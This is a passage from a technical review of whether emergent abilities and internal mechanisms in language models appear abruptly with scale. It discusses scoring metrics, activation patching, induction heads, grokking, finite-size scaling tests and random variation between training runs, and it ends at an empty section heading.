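*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence against a purely score-based explanation. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the results against training loss. At a given loss, models of different sizes did about equally well. On eight benchmarks, accuracy improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school-level maths problems in both languages), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

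For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability given to the correct option and with the Brier score. Both turned at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score for one question is

B = Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

where ŷⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75. A model that always picks option A with complete certainty scores 1.5 on average. Neither uses the question at all, so a drop from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has become less sure of its guesses. In the models that Du and colleagues trained, the Brier score did fall before the loss reached 2.2, but it was no better than 0.75 until then.

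They make the same criticism of the LaMDA test. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest LaMDA model does better. A curve can therefore be smooth even though nearly all of its points are worse than guessing. The probability of the correct option's text can be misleading in a similar way, since wrong options may become more probable at the same time.

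This refutes the general claim that jumps disappear once the score is continuous. It doesn't undermine the arithmetic results, and Du and colleagues did not try continuous scores on the maths problems. They also didn't find a jump at a particular model size. Scores improved gradually once loss fell below the threshold, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed it with enough training. Another 28 runs, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks. A threshold in loss becomes a threshold in parameters only when every model trains on the same number of tokens. The loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other model families either, because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it.

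Some other findings are also hard to explain by the choice of score alone. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly together. This would be an odd coincidence if each jump came from its own score. Berti and colleagues point out that training runs can fall into two clusters even under continuous scores.

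### Averages that hide a transition

Continuous scores can also hide a real jump, especially when they average over many tokens. If a new mechanism cuts the loss from 4 to 1 on one token in every 1,000, the average loss falls by just 0.003.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a smooth average loss routinely hides sudden gains in individual skills. They hypothesize that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which it learns in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(b+1)). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever it needs a later one, and the combined frequency of those later skills is roughly proportional to n^(−b). The average loss therefore follows a smooth power law even if a model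 acquires each skill all at once. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on toy datasets, but their evidence from large language models is tentative.

If they are right, a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that any particular mechanism grows smoothly. The pᴸ argument assumes a smooth loss on the tokens of one task, but the well-established scaling laws describe the average over all text, so researchers have to check the loss on the task itself. Barez and colleagues make a related point about training. A transition shows up as a bump in the loss curve only if it is large enough to affect the overall loss, and most are too small, so the lack of a bump does not show that nothing happened.

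Looking at individual examples can reveal jumps that an average hides. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups examples whose losses change together during training, and finds many sudden drops that don't show in the average loss. These drops occur over training time. Applying the method across model sizes would be harder, because a curve with only four points can look like a step by chance. Hu and colleagues saw a simpler difference between examples in their programming problems. One problem became easier as model size increased, while scores on a harder one stayed near zero. Fitting each problem separately gave them better predictions in most cases.

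Patching experiments average over prompts in the same way. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, patching redirected 67% of rhymes. All five pairs of prompts may have switched about two-thirds of the time, or three pairs may have always switched while one sometimes did and one never did. The second pattern would suggest a mechanism that is fully present for some rhymes and absent for others.

### Flipped outputs and shifted logits

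A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, before it produces probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 0 means the two tokens are equally likely, and a difference of 3.5 means the token with the higher logit is about 33 times as likely as the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than any other patching score. Each component adds its output to a token's vector, and the logits are a mostly linear function of that vector, so a component can add a fairly fixed amount to the logit difference whatever the other components contribute. Its effect on probability is less consistent, because the same increase of 2 in a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40,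 depending on the starting probability.

Counting changed outputs exaggerates this further. For example, the original rhyme might start 6 logits ahead of the alternative in four models of increasing size, and a patch might shift the difference toward the alternative by 1, 2, 4 and 8 logits, doubling from one model to the next. If the models sample between the two rhymes, the patched models produce the alternative about 1%, 2%, 12% and 88% of the time. If they always pick the likelier rhyme, the three smaller models never produce the alternative and the largest always does.

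The Gemma 3 results of 1%, 0%, 0% and 67% use a score of this kind. The mechanism could be missing from the three smaller models, or it could already push them towards the new rhyme, but too weakly to change the output. Measuring the shift in logits could distinguish these possibilities, which the share of redirected rhymes can't do.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) tested GPT-2 Small, an early model with about 124 million parameters, on completing sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Patching a single direction in one feed-forward block removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names but changed only 4.2% of the predictions. However, patching the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer, and the paper shows that the narrower patch had activated a pathway the model doesn't normally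 use for this task. A more sensitive score, such as the logit difference, is more likely to detect a weak mechanism, but it also picks up effects that the patch itself creates.

Logit difference has other weaknesses. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model can appear to help, because it makes a previously favoured wrong answer less likely. They advise also looking at the two answers separately. Logit differences can be hard to compare across models too, because models often differ in the overall scale of their logits. A shift of 2 logits may be large for one model and small for another. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) also reports probabilities, partly for this reason.

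Scoring by probability alone can miss a component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for attention heads that matter in the same names task, including two that work against the correct answer. They patched activations from a normal prompt into an altered one, where the correct name had an average probability of only 3%, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's, which required a fall of 2.7 points. One harmful head caused a fall of 2.2 points, so the rule missed it. With logit difference as the score, the rule found both.

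That rule also compares each head with the others in its model, so a head with the same effect in two models could count as detected only in the one where the other heads vary less.

### Fractions of an effect and the accuracy of probes

Researchers often divide a patch's effect by the largest effect they expect. Zhang and Nanda use

F = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_normal − M_altered)

where M is the logit difference in each run. F is 0 if the patch restores nothing and 1 if it restores everything. It tracks the share of an effect that passes through the patched component, which isn't the same as the strength of the effect. If a small model's normal and altered runs differ by 2 logits and the patch restores 1, F is 50%. If a large model's runs differ by 8 and the patch restores 4, F is still 50%, although the effect has quadrupled. In a model too small to do the task, the denominator is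 close to zero and F can take almost any value. Even in a model that does the task well, such fractions can leave the range from 0 to 100%: the patches on GPT-2 Small score between −8% and 140.7% on a similar measure.

The result also depends on details that readers may overlook. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) measures how much of a model's performance survives when only a proposed circuit keeps working normally. The figure changed when the researchers disabled connections instead of whole components, used activations from other prompts instead of averages, or intervened at every token position. The order of averaging and dividing also matters. If a patch restores 5 logits of a 10-logit effect on one prompt and all of a 1-logit effect on another, averaging first gives 55%, while averaging the two percentages gives 75%.

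A probe's accuracy ranges from chance to 100%. Suppose activations for two equally common labels form two identical bell curves, with centres d standard deviations apart. The best possible probe is right about 69% of the time when d is 1, 84% when d is 2 and 98% when d is 4. Accuracy therefore levels off while the curves are still moving apart. With 100 possible rhyme words, chance is 1%, and the right word has to score higher than all 99 others, so accuracy can stay low for a long time and then rise steeply. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more numbers to fit noise with, so researchers need to repeat the random-label check at each model size.

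| Score | What it is meant to track | Is it linear in that quantity? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Accuracy on each token | No, it is about pᴸ |
| Token edit distance | Accuracy on each token | Approximately |
| Probability of the right answer | Strength of a patch's effect on the logits | No, it flattens near 0 and 1 |
| Share of outputs flipped | Strength of a patch's effect on the logits | No, it is flat and then steep |
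| Logit difference | Strength of a patch's effect on the logits | Yes, though scales differ between models |
| Fraction of an effect recovered | Strength of a patch's effect on the logits | Only while the denominator stays the same |
| Probe accuracy | How clearly activations separate the labels | No, it levels off near 100% |

### Deciding that a mechanism is present

Even a linear score can produce an artificial threshold if researchers turn it into a yes or no. A natural rule is to count a mechanism as present once the 95% confidence interval for its effect excludes zero. The model size at which the mechanism first passes this test depends on the number of prompts, because more prompts narrow the interval. Suppose the effect is 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 logits in four successive model sizes, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With n prompts, the interval extends about 1.96/√n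 on either side of the estimate. If the estimates are accurate, the mechanism first counts as present at the third size with 100 prompts, at the second with 400, and at the first with 2,500.

The rule can also make neighbouring sizes look different when the data don't show that they are. With 100 prompts, the interval for the second model includes zero and the interval for the third just excludes it. But the difference between the two models is 0.1 logits, with an interval of about ±0.28, which also includes zero. A claim that something changed between two sizes needs a direct test of that difference.

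It is safer to report the size of the effect for every model and to decide in advance on the smallest effect worth counting. Showing that a mechanism is absent then requires the effect's whole uncertainty interval to lie below that value, because an interval that includes zero may also include a substantial effect.

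## Thresholds inside the model

A jump can remain even with a well-chosen score and a dense set of model sizes, because networks contain steps that respond sharply to small changes. Two circuits may compete for the output, a mechanism may need several parts at once, or an algorithm may not fit into a network below a certain depth or size. In the first two cases, a jump can appear even though the underlying circuits or parts change gradually.

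### Circuits that compete for the output

Suppose that one circuit in a model raises the logit of answer A and another raises the logit of answer B. At 1 billion parameters, A's logit is 6 higher than B's. Each doubling of model size adds 0.5 to A's logit and 2 to B's, so the gap shrinks by 1.5 per doubling and the two logits are equal at 16 billion parameters.

| Parameters | B's lead in logits | Chance of B when sampling | Likelier answer |
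|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −6 | 0.2% | A |
| 4 billion | −3 | 5% | A |
| 8 billion | −1.5 | 18% | A |
| 16 billion | 0 | 50% | Tie |
| 32 billion | 1.5 | 82% | B |
| 64 billion | 3 | 95% | B |

If the model samples its answers, the chance of B follows an S-shaped curve with a transition width of about 7.6. If the model always gives the likelier answer, it switches entirely from A to B at 16 billion parameters. Across many prompts, this switch is also gradual, because A's head start differs from prompt to prompt. If the head start has a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the share of prompts on which B wins rises from 10% to 90% over a sixfold increase in model size. So competition doesn't guarantee an abrupt change. For the chance of sampling B to rise from 10% to 90% within one doubling of model size, the gap would have to move by 4.4 logits.

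Nothing new appears inside this model at 16 billion parameters. B's circuit contributes at every size and grows steadily.

The internal change can also be abrupt if the competition happens earlier in the network. An attention head divides its attention between positions using the same formula that turns logits into probabilities. If its score for one position gradually overtakes its score for another as models get larger, the head can switch to the first position over a small range of sizes, and what it passes to later layers changes too. This could make even the logit difference at the output jump.

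The best-understood competition of this kind lies behind grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy of small networks that learn modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113. The trained network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. For inputs a and b, it gives each possible answer c a logit of about

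Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where the wₖ are five frequencies and the αₖ are constants. All five waves peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues then tracked two losses through training, one calculated with only the five key frequencies and the other with those frequencies removed. Both changed smoothly before accuracy on new examples jumped at around 10,000 passes through the data, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this as a contest between the general algorithm and the memorised one. The two measures relied on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by examining a fully trained network.

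*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that the general algorithm replaces memorisation because it is more efficient, although it is slower to learn. More efficient means that it needs smaller parameters to produce equally strong logits, and weight decay favours small parameters. Memorising becomes less efficient with every extra example, so there is a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient. The paper predicted and confirmed that a network that already generalises would go back to memorising if trained further on less data than this.

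Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to model size in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained one-layer transformers of several widths on the same addition task, with 11 random seeds for each combination of width and dataset size. A network with vectors of 64 numbers generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one with vectors of 32 needed 4,000. So with a suitable fixed amount of data, a wider network can generalise where a narrower one only memorises.

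Huang and colleagues then made the networks memorise unrelated data at the same time. Accuracy on new additions stayed near zero until the model was about 1,570 times as large as the one that sufficed for addition alone. The location of this parameter threshold therefore depends heavily on what else the model has to learn. They suggest that pretraining a language model may delay abilities in the same way, because it also mixes facts to memorise with rules to learn. The experiment is weaker evidence about mechanisms than about abilities, because they inferred which circuit dominated from accuracy on new examples and did not look for the circuits inside the networks.

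Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two sides of such a contest separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo a prime, and timed how long each size took to generalise. They also timed how long it took to memorise the same amount of information with random labels. Memorisation time followed

T ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 f)

where T is in passes through the data and f is the fraction of the model's storage capacity that the data would fill. A model whose capacity is half full needs about 3,100 passes, and one five times as large needs about 37. Generalisation time falls less steeply with size, so the two curves cross. Near the crossing, small models that generalise straight away give way to larger ones that memorise first and generalise later.

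The crossing predicted where this delay would begin, though with a systematic offset. Two smooth curves can therefore produce a threshold in model size. The threshold applies only to the delay, since models on both sides of it learn to divide. It also changes with the prime. Song and Ye extended their fitted curves to larger primes and predicted that for primes above about 168, no model size would show the delay consistently. For 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tested showed it in all ten runs.

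### Mechanisms that need several parts

Some mechanisms are useful only when all their parts work. The arithmetic is similar to that of exact-match scoring, where every part of an answer must be correct, but here the parts depend on each other inside the network.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The researchers left some combinations out of the training set, including small blue triangles, and tracked when the model learned to draw them. The model had roughly learned shape and size by the fourth pass through the data, but it kept drawing small triangles in red, the more common colour, until about the fortieth. The researchers scored the images with three probes, one for each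 property. The average of the three scores rose fairly smoothly, while their product stayed low and then jumped when the model got the colour right.

The product is partly a choice of score, but colour was also a real bottleneck, because its own probe was the last to improve. Okawa and colleagues explain the general pattern with a simple model. If a network has probability p of learning each of n parts at every step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

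P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With one part, training time must increase 22-fold for P to rise from 10% to 90%. With three parts it must increase 5.4-fold, and with ten parts 2.9-fold. Extra parts narrow the rise because the chance that a part is still missing shrinks exponentially with training time, much faster than a power law. Under a power law, longer answers shift the rise in exact match without narrowing it. Whether extra parts sharpen a transition across model sizes therefore depends on how each part improves with size. Okawa and colleagues varied training time and data, and did not measure this.

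The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* notes that researchers may not know how to break a task into parts until some model can do the task, so they can't track the parts in advance.

Induction heads are the clearest case in language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers during training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a measure of how much it gains from the text in between. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 (in units of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. In small models, removing these heads eliminated much of the gain. For the largest models, the evidence is only that the two changes coincided, based on just 15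 snapshots per model.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts behind this jump. They trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward blocks to label an image after seeing two labelled examples. For a long time, the models guessed between the two labels and were right half the time. Then accuracy rose suddenly to almost 100%.

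The researchers repeated the training with parts of the computation clamped, meaning fixed in their finished form from the start. The sudden drop in loss remained when they clamped only the attention to the previous token. When they clamped everything the first layer does, the drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they clamped everything except copying the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. They conclude that three sub-circuits interact: one passes each token's identity to the next position, one finds the match, and one copies the answer. Each follows a fairly smooth curve when the other two are already in place.

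A simplified version of their toy model shows why the combination looks sudden. Let three numbers a, b and c stand for the strengths of the sub-circuits, and let training reduce the loss

L = ½(1 − abc)²

The gradient increases a at a rate of bc(1 − abc), which is tiny while b and c are tiny. If all three start at 0.01, the product takes about 98 units of time to reach 10% of its final value and only about 2 more to reach 90%. If b and c are fixed at 1 instead, a takes about 2.2 units to go from 10% to 90%, after almost no delay. The rise is about as quick in both cases, but the first looks abrupt because it follows a long flat stretch.

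The length of that stretch depends on the data and the architecture. Singh and colleagues found that more image classes slowed the matching sub-circuit, while more labels slowed copying. Models with only one attention head in the second layer still learned the task, but later than models with eight. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues prove in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that, in a simplified two-layer network, three quantities making up the induction head emerge in a fixed order, and the total time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

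### Algorithms that need a minimum depth or capacity

Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never formed induction heads, however long they trained. At the second A in a sequence such as "A B … A", an induction head has to find the B that followed the first A. The vector at B initially contains only B and its position. A first layer therefore has to copy A into that vector before a second layer can search for A, and widening a single layer doesn't add this step.

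To test the explanation, they changed the architecture. An attention head finds a position by comparing its own query with that position's key, so they let each head mix the keys of neighbouring tokens:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. The key at B can now include A without any help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in their use of context, and deeper models showed it earlier in training.

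This two-layer minimum is a true step, because a model can't have one and a half layers, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of parameters. A one-layer model with vectors of 1,024 numbers has about 4.2 million attention parameters under the usual design, twice as many as a two-layer model with vectors of 512, yet only the smaller model can form an ordinary induction head. Any released language model is also far deeper than two layers. A mechanism that needed 50 layers could produce a threshold among current models, but someone would have to show that the depth is necessary, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads by removing the need for a second layer.

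Limits on storage don't produce a sharp step, because a model slightly too small to memorise its whole training set can still memorise most of it. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their training set for division modulo 113 contains about 43,000 bits if the answers are treated as random, so memorising it should take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest models that learned the task almost perfectly were a little below this size, presumably because a rule for division takes less space than a list of answers.

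### Why sudden training does not establish a size threshold

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (November 2025) makes the most explicit recent claim of a phase transition in a language model. It trained one architecture, with 3.6 million parameters and eight layers, on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint the model generated text, and a word counted as correct if it occurred in the training text. The study reports that between about 230 and 250 passes through the data, the average length of correct words rose sharply (from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters overall) and the number of different incorrect words peaked.

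The study also counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words and divided the variance of each count by its mean. Random, independent events have a ratio of 1. The ratio for correct words began near 1 and later fell below it, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. The study interprets this swap as a sign of new order, but a rise in the fraction of correct words would produce it even if their positions stayed random. If a fraction q of words are correct and randomly positioned, the number of correct words in a window has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q), so the ratio is 1 − q. For incorrect words, the ratio is q. As q rises, the first ratio therefore falls and the second rises.

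The other measures also depend on the same list of correct words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The timing is also imprecise, because the study describes text from step 300 as still approaching the transition. Most importantly, the study never varies model size, leaving that to future work.

The other training-time experiments have the same gap. Nanda and colleagues' main results come from a single model size, and so do Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments. Olsson and colleagues did compare sizes. In their models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in the same window of training and the gain from context ended up about the same regardless of size, which counts against a size threshold above one layer. To show that sudden learning creates a size threshold, researchers would have to measure when the same mechanism forms in models of many sizes.

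### The physicist's test

Physicists face a similar problem when they simulate a magnet. As it cools past a critical temperature, its atoms align, but in a simulation with few atoms the change is always somewhat gradual. They therefore repeat the simulation with more and more atoms. At a true phase transition, the range of temperatures over which the atoms align keeps shrinking, roughly as

width ∝ L^(−1/ν)

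where L is the length of the system and ν is a constant. If the width levels off instead, the change is a smooth crossover, however steep it looked at any one size.

This test needs two separate variables, one that moves the system through the transition and another that sets the system's size, and model size can't be both. Anyone who claims that a mechanism appears at 20 billion parameters is using model size in place of temperature, so they would have to increase something else as the system size, such as the difficulty of the task. Alternatively, researchers could use model size as the system size and vary the number of training tokens. They could then make models ten times larger at each step and measure the range of token counts over which the mechanism appears. If that range shrinks from tenfold to 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold, its logarithm is halving at each step, as expected for a transition.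 If the range settles at threefold, the change is a crossover. Either approach would need many model sizes, many token counts and repeated training runs.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, carried out the most careful version so far, on addition modulo a prime p. They kept the model fixed and used p as the size of the system and the fraction of pairs in the training set in place of temperature. They rejected width, depth and parameter count as measures of system size because changing these produces a different kind of model rather than a larger version of the same system. They measured internal order, m, by comparing the variation in the model's activations along its five strongest directions with the variation along the rest. Their first sweep on addition covered 13 primes, 10 training fractions and 50 seeds, or 6,500 training runs.

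The curves of m grew steeper as p increased. Bi and colleagues then computed a quantity that physicists call a Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets denote averages over training runs. It depends on the shape of the spread between runs but not on its overall scale, and at a true transition the curves for different system sizes should cross at one point. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, and near 0.42 in a second sweep with larger primes. The variance between runs also peaked near the transition. A power law that grows without limit fitted the height of this peak better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 AIC points in the second sweep.

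That is decent evidence of a real transition, though Bi and colleagues tested only one simple curve that levels off, and they could not tell whether m would jump or change continuously in an infinitely large system. The transition also occurs as the amount of data changes, for a fixed model on an increasingly hard task, so it doesn't give a threshold in parameters.

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, tested eight network sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters. The task was XOR, which has only four possible inputs, so there was no separate test set. Wang linked the parameters in an artificial graph, let large gradients spill over to neighbouring parameters, and measured how the largest resulting cascade grew with the number of parameters. The exponent of this growth changed continuously, from about 0.90 before the network learned the task to about 1.20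 afterwards. This result describes how gradients behave during training, but it doesn't test whether learning becomes more abrupt in larger networks.

A threshold can also move as networks grow. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the threshold for learning shifted slightly in two-layer networks as their width and input dimension increased together, but very wide networks required too much computation to test. For transformers, *From Approximation to Emergence* lists proving how transitions scale with size as an open problem in attention models more realistic than linear ones, which omit the softmax that lets one position outweigh another.

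## Random variation between training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can end with different mechanisms. The seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data, and either can affect what a network learns. Yet nearly every published curve of a mechanism against model size uses one training run per size, because a second run costs as much as the first. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares this to studying a population through a single member. If chance helps decide whether a run acquires a mechanism, a jump between two sizes may be due only to chance differences between the runs.

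Using the same seed at every size, which is standard practice, doesn't control for this random variation. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the starting weights a seed generates for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it generates for a larger one.

### How chance alone can produce a threshold

Suppose that size makes no difference and that every run has a 50% chance of acquiring a mechanism. With one run at each of four sizes, there are 16 equally likely patterns of absence and presence. In three of them, the mechanism is absent up to some size and present in every larger model. Chance therefore produces a clean threshold 3 times in 16. If researchers examine three model families, the probability that at least one shows such a pattern is

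1 − (13/16)³ ≈ 46%

and that family is the one most likely to end up in a paper.

A more realistic assumption is that larger models acquire the mechanism more often. If the probability rises steadily across the four sizes, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%, training one model at each size will show a clean threshold 54% of the time. The threshold falls between the first two sizes in 15% of cases, between the middle two in 23% and between the last two in 15%. Researchers working on different model families could then disagree about where the mechanism appears, even though every family has the same steady rise in probability.

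### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on networks small enough to train hundreds of times. In the counting task, a transformer receives two numbers and lists every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds long numbers and writes the answer backwards, with markers that help it line up the digits. For counting, they trained on lengths up to 30 and tested at 60. For addition, they trained on lengths up to 35 and tested at 40. A network could pass only by learning a procedure that works on longer inputs. They varied the numbers of layers and attention heads separately, and trained each size with 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

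They then drew a size curve for each seed, as if it were the only one, and scored its shape with two measures from earlier work:

breakthroughness = R / √(median of Δ²)

linearity = R / √(mean of Δ²)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest scores (negative if the curve falls) and the Δs are the changes from one size to the next. A curve that reads 0, 1, 2, 90, 91 has a breakthroughness of 91 and a linearity of about 2. If it climbs from 0 to 91 in four equal steps, both are 4. Some seeds produced a sudden jump and others a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings.

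At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy on the longer inputs and one with low accuracy. A seed's curve jumps when its run at one size falls in the low cluster and its run at the next size falls in the high one. The curve looks smooth when runs at neighbouring sizes fall in the same cluster, because the accuracy of each cluster changes only gradually as networks grow.

On the addition task, the most common accuracy across training runs jumped at a certain model size. The mean accuracy rose more smoothly, as did the share of runs that got more than 20% of the long additions right. The average accuracy of those successful runs also improved gradually. Anyone who trained only one network per size would probably have seen something like the jump, because a single run usually lands near the most common accuracy.

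Exact-match scoring can itself create clusters, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score. For each test sequence, they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged these values over sequences. This score improves gradually if a network gradually improves on its worst token. The runs still formed two clusters on addition. On counting, the failing runs were more spread out, but they still formed a separate bump where the split was clearest.

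The results include one abrupt change. On addition, no run succeeded at the smallest sizes, but a group of highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. On counting, single-layer networks were almost perfect at the trained lengths but never handled the longer sequences, however wide they were. Like the two-layer minimum for induction heads, these thresholds are in the number of layers or heads, not parameters.

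A single run per size would probably miss a minimum of this kind. If 10% of runs at some size learn the ability, a single run will fail to learn it 90% of the time, and even ten runs will all fail 35% of the time.

Training runs can also become less likely to succeed as networks grow. On the counting task, average accuracy in four-layer networks fell and then recovered as width increased. The successful runs kept improving with width, and only the share of runs that succeeded fell and then rose. In a model family with one run per size, a mechanism could therefore seem to appear, vanish and return.

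### Runs that learn at different times

The counting and addition results concern only behaviour, since Zhao and colleagues did not look inside the networks. Baherwani and colleagues used patching experiments to tie such jumps to newly learned attention patterns. They also found that different seeds of the same Pythia model learn the same task at very different points in training. This suggests one way two clusters can arise. If training stops at a fixed point, some runs have learned the task and others haven't.

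Suppose the typical time to acquire a mechanism halves whenever model size doubles. Suppose also that the logarithm of the acquisition time follows a bell curve across runs, with about two-thirds of runs within a factor of two of the typical time. At the size where the typical time equals the length of training, half of the finished models have the mechanism. At half that size 16% do, and at twice that size 84% do. The transition width, meaning the factor by which size must grow for this share to rise from 10% to 90%, is about 5.9. Without random variation, the same assumptions would give a sharp threshold. Varying the seed blurs the threshold that a fixed training budget creates, but each family still shows a step.

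### Partly retrained language models

Training a language model from scratch 80 times would be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took two trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and gave their final attention layer and output layer new random weights. They then trained all the parameters further on mixtures of news text and practice questions for MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. They used 80 sets of random weights for each mixture, but only 20 for some mixtures in the larger model.

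| Parameters | MMLU share of training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Near 0% in one cluster, 25% or more in the other |
| 0.5 billion | 20% | Around 25% or more in all runs |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | Around 25% or more in all runs |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model doesn't produce a valid answer. The clusters therefore mainly separate runs that relearned the multiple-choice format from runs that didn't. Some runs in the upper cluster also recovered part of the knowledge the questions test.

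The clusters remained when the researchers used the loss on the answers instead of accuracy. To check that they weren't an accident of sampling, they applied Hartigan's dip test, which computes

D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

where F(x) is the share of runs with a loss of at most x, and G is the single-peaked distribution that comes closest to F. D is near zero for a large sample with one peak, and reaches 0.25 if half the runs sit at one value and half at another. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model with 10% MMLU data, the test gave p < 0.001, so a dip that large would be very unlikely if the true distribution had a single peak. The test does not show how many peaks there are or what separates them. The loss on the general training data formed one smooth peak across 80 seeds, so nobody would have noticed the clusters by watching it.

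The comparison between the two sizes is less controlled than the comparison between mixtures, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two. The extra passes may account for part of the larger model's greater reliability.

Giving the top layers new weights may also be a poor substitute for a new training run. All 80 runs inherit their lower layers from one pretraining run, so they start with the same features and are probably more alike than 80 independent models would be. Other choices tend to make the runs differ more. The further training was short, and some of the failing runs might have recovered if it had continued. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately made the multiple-choice format compete with news text, and they acknowledge that their data is not enough to restore the original model's MMLU score.

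The experiment shows that training runs of a half-billion-parameter language model can split into clusters on one task, but we can't infer from it how often this would happen with models trained from scratch, or at what size. The same procedure would also be a poor test of rhyme planning if that mechanism is in the middle layers, because those layers would start out intact in every run.

### When failing runs have learned something else

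Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in a third experiment by training models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. The models learned to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit every such example in the training data. One moves the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the second rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On test sentences of this kind, a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the other.

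Some of the statements to copy in the training data also had a clause embedded in the middle, and these favour the correct rule. When 10% of the statements had an embedded clause, average accuracy jumped from almost zero to about 80%. But individual runs scored either 0% or 80% to 100%, and some still learned the wrong rule when every copied statement had an embedded clause.

With 90% embedded clauses, the scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller models lacked the capacity to apply either rule systematically. A researcher with one run per size might therefore see the score rise from 70% to 100% or fall to 0%. In the second case, the larger model would also have acquired a mechanism, but not the one the researcher was looking for.

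### Fifty Pythia runs that mostly agree

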